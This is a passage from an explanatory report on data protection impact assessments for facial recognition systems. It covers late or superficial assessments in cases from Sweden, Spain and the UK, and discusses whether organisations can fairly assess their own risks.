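| Assessment written after launch | A British school started without a DPIA | The first version is later than the first scan, or the text treats the installed system as a fixed fact |

An assessment can name a right and still fail in the first way, for example if its paragraph on freedom of assembly simply ends with "no impact expected". It should describe a person and an event, such as a union member who avoids a meeting because of the cameras, and give evidence of how likely that is. If most of the listed harms are to the organisation itself, such as fines or bad publicity, the author has probably assessed the wrong risks.

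Comparing alternatives is easy to confuse with showing necessity. The Skellefteå board said that it had tested several methods and that face recognition met its requirements best, but it did not tell the authority why the less intrusive methods were inadequate. In another Spanish case, the AEPD fined the organiser of Barcelona's Mobile World Congress €200,000 over a DPIA for face recognition at the entrance. TechPlugged's *GSMA fined for failing to carry out DPIA on biometric data collection* reports that the AEPD found the document superficial, partly on necessity. A reader can test an assessment's necessity argument by replacing "face recognition" with "fingerprints" throughout. If the argument still works as well, it probably does little to show why face recognition in particular is needed.

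Late assessments are the easiest failure to detect if the reader has the dates of the contract, the first enrolment and each version of the assessment. Chelmer Valley High School, the British school in the table, has around 1,200 pupils and began taking canteen payments by face recognition in March 2023. Local Government Lawyer's *School reprimanded for using facial recognition technology* reports that the UK regulator reprimanded the school for having no DPIA. *Facial Recognition Technology*, by the law firm Doyle Clayton, says the school also did not ask its data protection officer for advice and relied on "assumed consent" for about six months.

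A late DPIA can still be useful, because it can lead an organisation to switch off its face readers, but it can't fulfil the duty to assess the processing beforehand. According to one AEPD case file, an employer installed face readers for staff attendance in 2021 and prepared a DPIA only after the authority had published guidance on such systems. In *Case study*, on canteen payments in Scottish schools, the UK's ICO tells education authorities to carry out the DPIA before they engage with a supplier, which is earlier than the GDPR's wording requires.

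These signs justify further questions, but they don't prove a breach. For example, a two-page assessment may refer to a thorough test report in an annex. Length doesn't prove quality either, since a long assessment may repeat the same unsupported claim in every chapter.

### Whether organisations can judge themselves

Critics argue that self-assessment makes decisions that managers have already made look respectable. The organisation that wants the cameras describes their purpose, rates the risks and decides whether the remaining harm is acceptable. In Skellefteå, for example, the board used a risk assessment to conclude that it did not need an impact assessment. The problem goes beyond face recognition. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) observed in its annual report, *Memoria 2021*, that organisations often aim for purely formal compliance in their impact assessments without addressing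 the risks to people's rights. Regulators see more bad assessments than good ones, however, so the AEPD's experience may not be representative.

Secrecy makes flawed assessments harder to correct. In September 2022 a member of the public asked Aena for the DPIA of its face recognition trials at airports. Aena refused, citing its commercial interests, trade secrets and airport security. The applicant replied that he wanted to know about the risks to passengers, not how the technology worked, and that Aena could remove sensitive passages. Spain's transparency council upheld his complaint seven months later, in Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno's *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2023). In another case before the council, Aena used similar arguments against releasing its correspondence with the AEPD.

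After the fine, the AEPD refused to release the case file. The AEPD's 2026 *Resolución sobre solicitud de acceso a la información pública* accepts Aena's arguments about security and business secrets and refers the applicant to the published decision. That decision tells the public what the authority thought was wrong, but without the DPIA, other airports can't see how Aena argued its case, and passengers can't check whether the criticism was fair. Partial publication seems better, since a comparison between face recognition and card readers need not reveal how to bypass a security gate.

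The third objection is that no independent body has to check most assessments before a system launches. Outside scrutiny often began by chance. The Swedish authority learned of the school trial from the media, Bridges brought his own lawsuit, and an advocacy group and a passenger complained about Aena in March 2023. The AEPD decided the Aena case more than two and a half years later, after the system had been put into use and then stopped. Even a consultation beforehand had not prevented the system from being introduced.

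Defenders of self-assessment reply that the operator knows the system best and should remain responsible for it. If a regulator wrote every assessment, a police force could blame the regulator for its own mistakes, and regulators that already lack staff would have far more work. Outsiders can also test a written assessment. In Skellefteå, the regulator could use the board's own words to show what the board had failed to consider. In Bridges, the judges insisted on proper procedures because, in general, they tend to produce better-informed decisions and make authorities accountable whatever the outcome.

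Both sides can accept, as FRA does, that self-assessment needs outside checks. Some evidence suggests that such checks change what organisations do. The UK regulator wrote to North Ayrshire Council in January 2023 about face recognition in nine school canteens, saying among other things that the council should have done a DPIA first. The council then told its schools to stop using the technology, according to the law firm Magrath. Aena halted its biometric processing in June 2024, after the AEPD intervened. South Wales Police rewrote its policy on handling sensitive data after the regulator published a template.

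In all three examples, the pressure came from a regulator and not from the organisation's own assessment. It is harder to find a public case in which an internal assessment stopped a deployment, but some may go unrecorded. If a town council drops a plan after reading its draft DPIA, there is no complaint, fine or judgment. The published cases therefore can't show what share of assessments work. Organisations could help fill this gap by publishing a short note whenever an assessment leads them to abandon or substantially change a plan, with the original proposal and the finding that changed their minds.
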